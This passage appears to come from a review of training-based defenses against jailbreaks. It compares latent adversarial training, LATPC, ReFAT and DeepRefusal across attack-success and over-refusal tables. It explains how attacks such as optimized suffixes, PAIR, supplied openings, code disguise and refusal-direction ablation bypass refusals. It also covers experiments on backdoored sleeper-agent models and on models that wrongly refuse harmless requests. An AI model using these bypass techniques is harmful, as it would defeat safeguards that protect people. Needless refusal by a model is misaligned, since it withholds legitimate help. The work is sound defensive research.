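Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method against jailbreaks. Their training data paired each plain harmful request with a harmful answer from the weakly defended Zephyr-7B and a refusal from Llama 2. The final method combined refusal training with perturbations to the embeddings and to the activations in four deeper layers. They compared it with refusal training alone, embedding perturbations alone, and R2D2, a compute-intensive method that trains on optimized suffixes.

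Results are percentages averaged over three training runs. "Opening supplied" means the attacker writes the first words of the answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for optimized text. "Many examples" adds a GCG suffix to a prompt full of examples of compliance. Compute is relative to refusal training.

| Model | Direct request | PAIR | Opening supplied | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples | MMLU accuracy | Harmless requests answered | Compute |
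|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 | 93.6 | 1 |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 93.8 | 6,558 |
| Llama 2, embeddings | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 44.8 | 94.4 | 9 |
| Llama 2, embeddings and deeper layers | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 45.4 | 96.2 | 9 |
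| Llama 3, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 100 | 1 |
| Llama 3, embeddings and deeper layers | 0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 61.3 | 99.8 | 9 |

This is good evidence of transfer. The combined method used none of these attacks in training, yet it reduced the success of every jailbreak far more than refusal training on the same requests, and both Llama models still answered almost all the harmless requests. The method matched or beat R2D2 on nearly everything with about one seven-hundredth of the compute. However, it lowered Llama 3's MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points and Llama 2's conversation score from 0.633 to 0.586.

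The evidence that disturbing the deeper layers matters is much weaker. On Llama 2, disturbing the embeddings alone achieved most of the improvement. Adding the deeper layers lowered PAIR's success rate from 3.0% to 2.5%, with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.6 points, so this difference could easily be chance. The drop for GCG, from 1.9% to 0.7%, is more convincing but still small. For Llama 3, there is no comparison model trained with embedding disturbances alone.

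The exact rates also depend heavily on the judge. The table's rates come from the StrongREJECT judge. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the *HarmBench* judge instead, the success rate of the many-examples attack on the original Llama 2 rose from 21% to 95%. For the model trained with embedding disturbances, PAIR's rate rose from 3% to 18%, the same as for R2D2. The ranking of the methods stayed similar, but a reader who saw only the StrongREJECT figures would think defenses had nearly stopped PAIR.

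Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted version on Llama 3. It reduced general ability less than the targeted version and defended nearly as well against several attacks, but it did much worse against GCG and attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Both push the model toward the start of a compliant answer, and the targeted search does roughly the same. The targeted model still had obvious gaps. The team found by hand that presenting a harmful request as a question about history could work.

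### Hidden triggers and unwanted knowledge

Hidden triggers are a different kind of test for the method, because the developer knows what kind of bad behavior to look for but not what sets it off. Sheshadri and colleagues applied direct preference optimization, with and without disturbed activations, to five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

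With the keyword present, the original models scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Preference training alone left all five scores negative, and one got slightly worse. Adding the disturbances raised the scores to between 0.0 and 2.8. These models scored between 3.1 and 4.3 without the keyword, and every one scored lower with it, so the keywords still had some effect. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that this training solves the sleeper-agent problem.

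In another version of the experiment, the training prompts included approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. This raised the scores of all five latently trained models by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points. Even inexact triggers were therefore useful as training data, although latent adversarial training is designed to work without knowledge of the attack.

The third set of experiments tried to remove knowledge from models instead of training them to refuse to reveal it. On Llama 2, adding latent perturbations to a method for forgetting the Harry Potter books reduced a score for how familiar the model remained with them from 4.2% to 2.7%, and from 3.8% to 1.2% when the questions were in Spanish. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On Zephyr-7B, adding the perturbations also improved two methods for removing knowledge about dangerous biology and cyberattacks, as measured by multiple-choice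 tests.

But the knowledge was easy to restore. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance in the models without latent training and 60% in those with it. Latent training had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing most of it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuits behind harmful behavior.

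### A version with calibration against over-refusal

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, tried to reduce the over-refusal that this kind of training causes. Their method, LATPC, replaces the search for δ with a formula. They start from a refusal direction d, computed from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and keep only the entries that vary least from pair to pair, on the theory that these are the most reliable signs of harm. During training, each harmful request loses that part of its signal:

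h' = h − λ(M ⊙ d)

M is a list of ones and zeros that marks the entries to keep, ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and λ sets the strength. The model learns to refuse despite the loss.

Calibration happens later, while the model is in use. A probe at each layer estimates the probability that a prompt is harmless but sounds harmful. If the probability is above a low threshold P₀, the system moves the activations just far enough along the probe's direction w to bring it down to P₀:

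h' = h + t × w/|w|, where t = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / |w|

Here b is the probe's constant term. The number t is negative, so the prompt moves toward the region of plainly harmless ones.

Yi and colleagues tested LATPC and both earlier forms of latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B. The results on the *HarmBench* requests are below, in percent. "Template search" combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens, and GPTFuzzer automatically generates variations on jailbreaks.

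| Training | GCG | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | Template search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 6.3 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 12.6 | 40.3 | 3.8 | 87.4 | 18.6 |
| Untargeted | 2.5 | 39.0 | 0.4 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

The targeted form again protected better than the untargeted one against PAIR, and far better against template search. But the model refused 45% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 10% before training. Sheshadri and colleagues had found hardly any over-refusal, probably because they used easier harmless requests.

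LATPC's over-refusal rate is uncertain. It is 26.2% in the main results but 36.2% in the calibration experiment, for what should be the same model. The second figure is probably right, because it matches the stated improvement of 16.1 points from 52.3% without calibration. If so, LATPC refuses almost as many harmless requests as untargeted training.

The same experiment makes it hard to attribute the protection against template search to the training. Turning calibration off raised that attack's success rate from 13.8% to 67.9% on Llama 3 but lowered it from 26.4% to 10.7% on Mistral-7B. The probe was trained only on harmless prompts, some of which sounded harmful, so its training did not teach it to leave truly harmful ones alone. Calibration probably also moves the activations of some jailbreaks, with effects that vary by model.

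LATPC's protection was also inconsistent across requests and models. When Yi and colleagues used harmful requests from another collection, AdvBench, template search's success rate against the same Llama 3 model rose from 13.8% to 63%. On Qwen2-7B, LATPC reduced PAIR's success rate only from 84% to 74%.

### Why no one should need to know the attack

A network compresses an enormous range of possible prompts into a much smaller set of features and produces its answer from those features. Casper and colleagues infer that failures may be easier to find among the activations than among the inputs, which is the case for latent adversarial training.

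In the min-max formula, the training covers any attack that changes the activations by at most ε, whatever its text. This is only approximate for language models, because an attack that adds words also adds positions to the prompt, and the training disturbs only the positions in the plain request.

If the argument holds, a newly discovered attack family is less useful as training data, because the search should already have covered what it does, and more useful as a test, because the model was not trained on it. The usual approach is instead to find an attack and then train on it.

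*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives some mathematical support for expecting that disturbing embeddings during training protects against changes to the input. It analyzes a simplified transformer that is given several examples (x, y) of a linear relationship and must predict y for a new x. A matrix W turns each x into an embedding Wx, training disturbs the embeddings, and the attacker changes the last few examples. Changing x by Δ changes the embedding by WΔ, whose length is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of Δ. Training against embedding disturbances can therefore cover limited changes to the input, provided that W doesn't stretch them too much.

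Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and the bound falls as the disturbances used in training get larger. It also suggests that the singular values of W should be neither very large nor very small. Based on this, they added a penalty for uneven singular values, which improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in experiments with six language models and six jailbreaks. But the proof covers only a linear model, limited numerical changes and disturbances at the first layer, so it doesn't explain why the same training should work against a role-play, which can change a prompt as much as the attacker likes.

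### Activations that no prompt can produce

Some perturbed activations may not correspond to any possible prompt. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because searching the larger set of activations can cover failures that a search of real inputs would miss. However, the model may become less useful if it has to learn to withstand perturbations that no attacker can produce.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this objection for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. A vocabulary is finite, so prompts can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost surely won't produce another. This holds for random vectors and for vectors computed as a difference of averages, as the refusal direction is. Even if someone chooses a vector to hit a reachable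 point at one token, the activations almost surely diverge from those of the matching prompt at the next token.

The theorem addresses only exact matches, but for training it matters whether a prompt can come close enough to cause the same behavior. Prompts might come close without matching exactly, just as a randomly chosen real number is almost surely not a fraction but has fractions arbitrarily close to it. In more relevant experiments on three models, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered activations and to imitate steering by adding many examples to a prompt. Neither approach came close. Their searches could have missed a prompt that works, but the results suggest that steering can go well beyond what ordinary prompts achieve.

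This means that whether a model withstands disturbances is poor evidence of whether prompts can make it behave dangerously. Latent adversarial training can still be useful, because it protected against real jailbreaks in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, which shows that at least some of the disturbances resemble real attacks.

### Disturbances that are too local or too similar

Conversely, S may leave out activations that real attacks produce. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, point out that adding a bounded vector explores only the neighborhood of a plain request, while real jailbreaks may lie along curved paths that no such vector follows. They acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. When they enlarged the neighborhood by strengthening the disturbances beyond a certain point, Qwen2.5-7B became slightly less resistant to jailbreaks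 and refused more harmless requests, much as Kang and colleagues had found with images.

Their main objection is that each search produces one perturbation aimed at one answer chosen in advance. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful answer, such as a story, a piece of code or a reply in another language. A model trained on perturbations that lead only to straightforward compliance may not learn to prevent the other kinds of answer.

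Their retest of targeted training partly supports this. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 100 on three models and seven kinds of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted training reduced the score for translated requests from 15.8 to 6.4, so the protection spread to other languages. For requests hidden in code, the score fell only from 23.3 to 19.9, and the other two models also improved by only about three points. Chua and colleagues' defense was also weak against requests hidden in code on Llama-3.1-8B, though it works differently.

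Chen and colleagues' alternative learns 64 disturbance directions at once and needs no harmful answers. It adds each direction at layer 10 and measures the average shift that results at layer 20. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximizes the sum of C's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. The sum is large when the shifts are big and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a sum of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 disturbances.

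With this training, the score for requests hidden in code fell to between 6 and 9 on all three models. Llama-3-8B refused 20% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 38% after targeted training and 10% originally. A wider range of disturbances thus seems to have improved protection while causing less over-refusal than targeted training.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the directions rather than their number. They compared a single targeted direction, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions, and all 512, and found that the 64 worked as well as the 512. But going from one direction to 64 changes the number, the variety and the search method at once. Comparing the 64 dissimilar directions with 64 similar ones would have tested this explanation better.

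### Where known attacks still come in

Even training that uses no attack prompts still depends on known attacks. Someone has to choose the layers, the limit ε and when to stop, and Casper and colleagues' results show that bad choices can make a model more vulnerable. The size of a disturbance has no obvious meaning, so the practical way to choose ε is to test which value makes the model most resistant to some set of attacks. The results for reconstructed triggers also show that knowledge of an attack can improve training designed not to need it.

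An attack family used to choose these settings is no longer an independent test, even if none of its prompts were in the training data. Developers therefore need at least two sets of known attacks, one for tuning the method and another that they don't use until the model is finished. Finding new families through interpretability helps supply both. Latent adversarial training may also change what such searches find, since *Latent adversarial training (LAT) improves the representation* reports that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions.

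## Training against the refusal direction

Latent adversarial training searches for a damaging disturbance at every step. When interpretability research has already identified one, developers can train against it directly. The refusal direction is the most developed example, because researchers have followed it from its discovery to several trained defenses. Removing the direction is an attack that requires access to the model's internals. The defense transfers if a model trained to withstand the removal also resists attackers who can only write prompts.

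### What removing one direction does

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position, refusals dropped sharply and the models gave harmful answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

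These interventions show that the model uses the signal, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. An attacker can also remove the direction permanently by editing the weights, with little effect on general ability. For the largest model in each family, this edit changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points.

Something besides this direction can apparently still produce refusals, though. On *HarmBench* requests, the edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) but only 22.6% with it.

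Arditi and colleagues also found the first link between the refusal direction and attacks that use only text. When they added an optimized suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen-1.8B, the signal along that direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the optimized suffix, the attention heads that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But they tested only one suffix on one small model, and they acknowledge that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

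### Four attacks and a restoration test

Yu and colleagues tested the link more widely, on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They modified 400 harmful requests with four attacks: GCG's optimized suffixes, PAIR's rewriting by another model, AutoDAN's evolved prompts, and a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they averaged the shift in activations across the successful prompts and compared it with the reversed refusal direction.

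In all but the earliest layers, the shifts were much more similar to the reversed direction than to a random one. The similarities reached at most about 0.5 on Llama and Mistral and 0.8 on Gemma, so on Llama and Mistral at least about three quarters of each shift's squared length lay in other directions. Yu and colleagues left out failed attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shift differs between successful and failed attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six jailbreaks all weakened the signal, by up to 83%.

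The restoration test is more informative. While the model processes a successful jailbreak, the researchers reset its signal along the direction to the average for the same harmful requests without an attack:

h' = h − r̂(r̂·h) + mean over unattacked requests of r̂(r̂·h)

Suppose a toy model's refusal direction is its first activation, and harmful requests average 4 along it. Restoring the signal would move a jailbroken request from (1, 6) to (4, 6). In the experiments, restoring the signal made all four attacks far less successful on all three models. It would not have affected an attack that left the signal alone, so this is good evidence that weakening the signal is a necessary part of how these attacks work.

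It is unclear whether the test has side effects. Yu and colleagues report that restoration barely changed scores for knowledge and conversation, and conclude that it doesn't damage the model. This is surprising, because Arditi and colleagues had found that raising the signal makes models refuse harmless requests, which should greatly lower conversation scores. Yu and colleagues label their scores "RFA", their abbreviation for removing the direction, so the scores may come from removing it rather than restoring it.

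Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, which would justify skipping the search. They compared the direction with 99 random ones of the same length and found that directions from the last few layers ranked near the extreme. This comparison is weak because a random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has very little effect. The printed formulas also add the direction instead of removing it, and their "safety" score falls as refusal becomes more likely. Taken literally, the formulas test whether the direction is unusually good at causing refusals.

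### How ReFAT trains the model

The resulting method is refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. It repeats three steps:

1. Every four training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and calculate a new refusal direction for each layer.
2. With probability p = 0.5, remove the direction from the activations on harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
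3. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

The loss, averaged over the training data, is

L = −p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal, activations unchanged) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

The first term forces the model to use other evidence of harm, while the second preserves its ordinary refusals. Recalculating the direction matters because training changes it. With a fixed direction, training might satisfy the first term by moving the refusal signal to a slightly different direction.

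The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 harmless ones that sound risky. The researchers trained for only one epoch, because more epochs tended to make the models more vulnerable. ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per step, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training. R2D2, which trains on optimized suffixes, needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward ones. R2D2 therefore needs about 1,000 times as many total passes as ReFAT. The paper's figure of 1,700 is right only for forward passes.

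### ReFAT's results on prompt attacks

Here are the attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, in percent, averaged over three judges. The ablation column gives the rate when the attacker removes the refusal direction. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Ablation | Harmless requests answered |
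|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
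| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

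The fairest comparison for ReFAT is with refusal training, which used the same data and produced nearly the same willingness to answer harmless requests. Few of the case reports had a control this good. GCG succeeded between about a fifth and a half as often after ReFAT as after refusal training, and PAIR's success rate was also lower by about half or more on every model. The training contained no jailbreak prompts, so the protection extended beyond attacks that remove the refusal direction. But on Gemma, human-written templates worked exactly as often after ReFAT as after refusal training.

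It is less clear how much of this protection depends on knowing the refusal direction. CAT searches for perturbations of the embeddings without knowing it, and did almost as well as ReFAT against GCG, or slightly better on Llama. Among the prompt attacks, ReFAT's distinctive strength was against PAIR, which had its lowest success rate against ReFAT on all three models. That is encouraging, since CAT's protection had earlier been least dependable against PAIR. A version of ReFAT that removed a random direction during training would have shown more directly how much finding the refusal direction contributed.

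The model trained with latent adversarial training resisted GCG and AutoDAN better than the ReFAT model. It also gave fewer harmful answers to requests with no attack (3.3% compared with 7.6%) and answered slightly more harmless requests. The ReFAT model did much better against PAIR and ablation, and kept a higher conversation score. Differences in data could account for some of these results, because Yu and colleagues trained the ReFAT model themselves but took the other ready-made from Sheshadri and colleagues. It is still striking that latent adversarial training gave little protection against ablation, since it searches broadly for harmful disturbances to the same kind of activations.

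The four prompt attacks were also not completely independent tests. The researchers had already used them in the analysis that inspired the method, and they chose p and the layers by attacking trial versions on small sets of requests. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a separate concern about ablation, that an attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts or another layer.

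ReFAT seems to change at what point in a response the model refuses, as well as how often it refuses. With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama tends to begin in a friendly tone and then give a harmful answer. The retrained model begins in the same tone but then declines or explains the danger. Qi and colleagues taught this kind of recovery with examples of interrupted harmful answers, while ReFAT apparently produced some of it without such examples.

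### Failures in Italian and in slang

Yu and colleagues found that the GCG suffixes that still worked on the retrained Llama often changed the style of the conversation. One led the model to answer in Italian, and another in very colloquial English. The researchers think these suffixes worked because they had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, so training had covered the signal only as it appears in that kind of text. They recommend calculating the direction from a more varied set of instructions.

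The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few examples, and the researchers didn't try the remedy. Later evidence suggests it fits some changes of language better than others. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), removing a direction calculated from Arabic stopped 51% of English refusals on Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the English direction stopped at most 2% of refusals of requests in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. If the signal carries over fairly well between ordinary languages but poorly to distorted spelling, a missing Italian direction may not be the whole reason for the Italian failure. The suffix could also have weakened the model's defenses in some other way and changed the language as a side effect.

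### DeepRefusal: random removal and harmful openings

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, extended the idea in a method called DeepRefusal. It removes the direction at random places in the network, including while the model writes its answer:

h' = h − Q·M·r̂(r̂·h)

Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token in that layer, and each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The refusal direction is removed only where both are 1, so at p = 0.5 a quarter of the activations lose it on average. The model has to refuse even though the direction is missing at some layers and tokens.

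DeepRefusal also borrows Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, so in some of its training examples the refusal comes after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Unlike ReFAT, it uses one fixed direction, calculated from the original model before training. Xie and colleagues tried recalculating the direction, but the new directions were unstable and often failed Arditi and colleagues' two tests: adding the direction should cause refusals, and removing it should prevent them.

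The next table gives attack success rates in percent. CodeAttack hides the request in code. "Old direction" means the attacker removes the original model's refusal direction, and "new direction" means the attacker removes one calculated from the retrained model. The last column is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused. The paper doesn't give this share for the original models.

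| Model | Human templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Opening supplied | Old direction | New direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | – |
| Refusal training | 3.0 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 39.5 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.5 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 28.5 |
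| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | 8.5 |
| Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 30.5 |

CodeAttack is the most interesting test of transfer because it has little in common with removing the refusal direction or supplying a harmful opening. HARC helped little against CodeAttack on Llama-3.1-8B. DeepRefusal worked much better on a similar Llama model, possibly because it trains the model to still refuse when the refusal signal is missing.

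On Mistral, however, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. Mistral also refused the fewest harmless requests. Gemma refused the most, and CodeAttack never worked on it. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but some of the apparent protection could come from a general tendency to refuse.

In the retrained Llama-2, removing the old refusal direction never bypassed refusal, but removing a new one did so 36.9% of the time. The model had evidently rebuilt part of its refusal mechanism around a different direction, which is the danger of training against a fixed one.

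### Which parts of DeepRefusal matter

Xie and colleagues varied p while keeping the training data the same, which separates the effect of removing the direction from that of the harmful openings. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| p | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, new direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 50 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 34 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
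| 0.3 | 0.8 | 22 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.3 cut CodeAttack's success rate to nearly zero and GCG's by more than half, while over-refusal rose by only 3.5 points. General caution can hardly explain a change that large, so this is the best evidence in the paper that training against the refusal direction protects against other families of attack.

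At p = 0.3, however, ablation still worked almost as often as before, probably because training at this setting removes the direction from only 9% of the activations, while the attacker removes it from all of them. Yet the model had become resistant to a jailbreak family not included in its training. Resistance to ablation is therefore a poor guide to resistance to jailbreaks, and a developer who tested only ablation would have rejected p = 0.3. Above 0.5, the model gained almost no further protection and refused far more harmless requests.

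The harmful openings matter too. Without them, DeepRefusal still reduced CodeAttack's success rate to 5.2%, but GCG succeeded 50% of the time and supplying the opening of the answer worked 83.7% of the time. With the openings but no removal, GCG also succeeded 50% of the time, and only combining the two reduced this to 2%. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of how suffixes work, but DeepRefusal's result against GCG can't be credited to removing the refusal direction alone. The GCG tests used only 100 requests, though repeating them with three random seeds gave similar averages.

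Xie and colleagues also tested a version that recalculates the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablation succeeded against it 75.8% of the time, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT on the same base model. Supplying the opening succeeded 76.2% of the time, although training on harmful openings alone had reduced that attack's success rate to 3%. Either the version omitted the openings or something went wrong in its training, so these results don't establish that ReFAT doesn't work.

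### Other directions and other languages

Because Wollschläger and colleagues had found several directions that control refusal, Xie and colleagues also attacked Llama-3-8B with directions constructed in three other ways. On the original model, removing a direction orthogonal to the usual one succeeded 90.6% of the time, and removing one that met the stricter test of independence succeeded 46.8% of the time. Neither attack worked after DeepRefusal training. The success rate for a direction taken from the boundary of a trained classifier fell from 66.9% to 1.3%.

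This shows that, at least on this model, the protection extends beyond the exact direction used in training. However, the attacks removed only one direction at a time. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers calculated the alternative directions from the original model or the retrained one, which can make a large difference, as the Llama-2 result shows.

The language results address ReFAT's reported weakness. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on 440 harmful requests in each of five languages: Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. On Llama-3-8B, it cut attack success rates from 20–29% to below 1% in every language. On Mistral, it cut the rate for French from 57.3% to 4.6%, and the highest remaining rate was 5.9%, for both Marathi and Malayalam. DeepRefusal's training included nothing designed for these languages.

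This result shows transfer to another attack family. However, the paper gives no results for ordinary refusal training on the same translations, so the refusal direction may contribute little to the improvement. The tests also differ from ReFAT's failures, in which a suffix optimized against the model happened to change its language. A defense could pass the translation tests and still fail against such a suffix.

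DeepRefusal left Llama-3's MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 72.4%. The model's conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, compared with 6.27 after ordinary refusal training. The paper's description of this loss as minimal is hard to justify for a chat model.

### Why refusal concentrates in one direction

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing without the refusal direction. Developers could also change the training data so that refusal does not depend so heavily on one direction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) does this by training on longer refusals that include explanations. After the direction was removed, models trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the original models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points.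 However, none of the retrained models stayed fully coherent after the removal.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for the concentration, which is that refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. Consider the loss on the first token of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the model's last activations is

g = Wp − w_r

Here p lists the predicted probability of each token, W contains a vector for each token, and w_r is the vector for the token that begins the refusal. Training moves the activations against the gradient and so toward w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful example pushes the activations toward the same vector.

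Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when all the rows point the same way and larger when they spread over several directions. For a table of the refusals' first tokens, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

Eight equally common openings give a stable rank of 8. If 90% of refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is only 1.1, however varied the rest are. Adding a few unusual refusals to an existing dataset would therefore hardly change the stable rank.

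The formula describes the training targets, so experiments are needed to tell whether the model's activations follow. Labunets studied this in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model had no refusal direction whose removal made a difference, but the model had one after supervised fine-tuning. In the final model, activations on 60 harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Training steps on refusals moved the activations roughly along the refusal direction, while steps on other answers moved them the opposite way. These results fit the explanation, but the checkpoints differ in too many ways to show which part of the training created the direction.

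In a more direct test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that no copy had an advantage from refusing more often. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals when the direction was removed. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on the 40 questions.

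The experiment supports the proposed cause, but only on a very small scale, with one small model in English. The attacker calculated the direction from the same questions used in the test and removed only that direction. Labunets says varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense.

Labunets tested no prompt jailbreaks, so there is no evidence yet that varied openings protect against anything except ablation. Some protection might carry over, because jailbreaks often weaken the same signal that ablation removes, and suffixes that target the opening of an answer might have more trouble suppressing sixteen kinds of refusal than one. However, spreading refusal over more directions doesn't necessarily create independent defenses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model along any of several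 geometrically distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. An attack that lowers this common tendency to refuse could succeed whatever words the refusal begins with.

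## Tests with attacks unlike those used in training

Researchers mostly tested defenses built on the refusal direction against attacks they knew about when they designed the defenses. A harder test uses a family of attacks that appeared after the defense was finished, or one that disguises requests in a way the training never imitated. Studies published in 2026 ran both kinds of test and found large gaps in defenses that had looked nearly complete.

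### Too few prompts or too weak a search

Hu and colleagues explain that adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The search for attacks may miss the worst perturbation of a given request, or the training set may leave out many of the requests people could write. They argue that research has focused on the first problem and neglected the second.

Attack prompts can be model-specific or data-specific. A model-specific prompt, such as an optimized suffix, exploits the peculiarities of one model and rarely works on others. A data-specific prompt is text that would plausibly come before a harmful answer in ordinary writing. Different models are trained on much of the same text, so a data-specific prompt should work on many of them.

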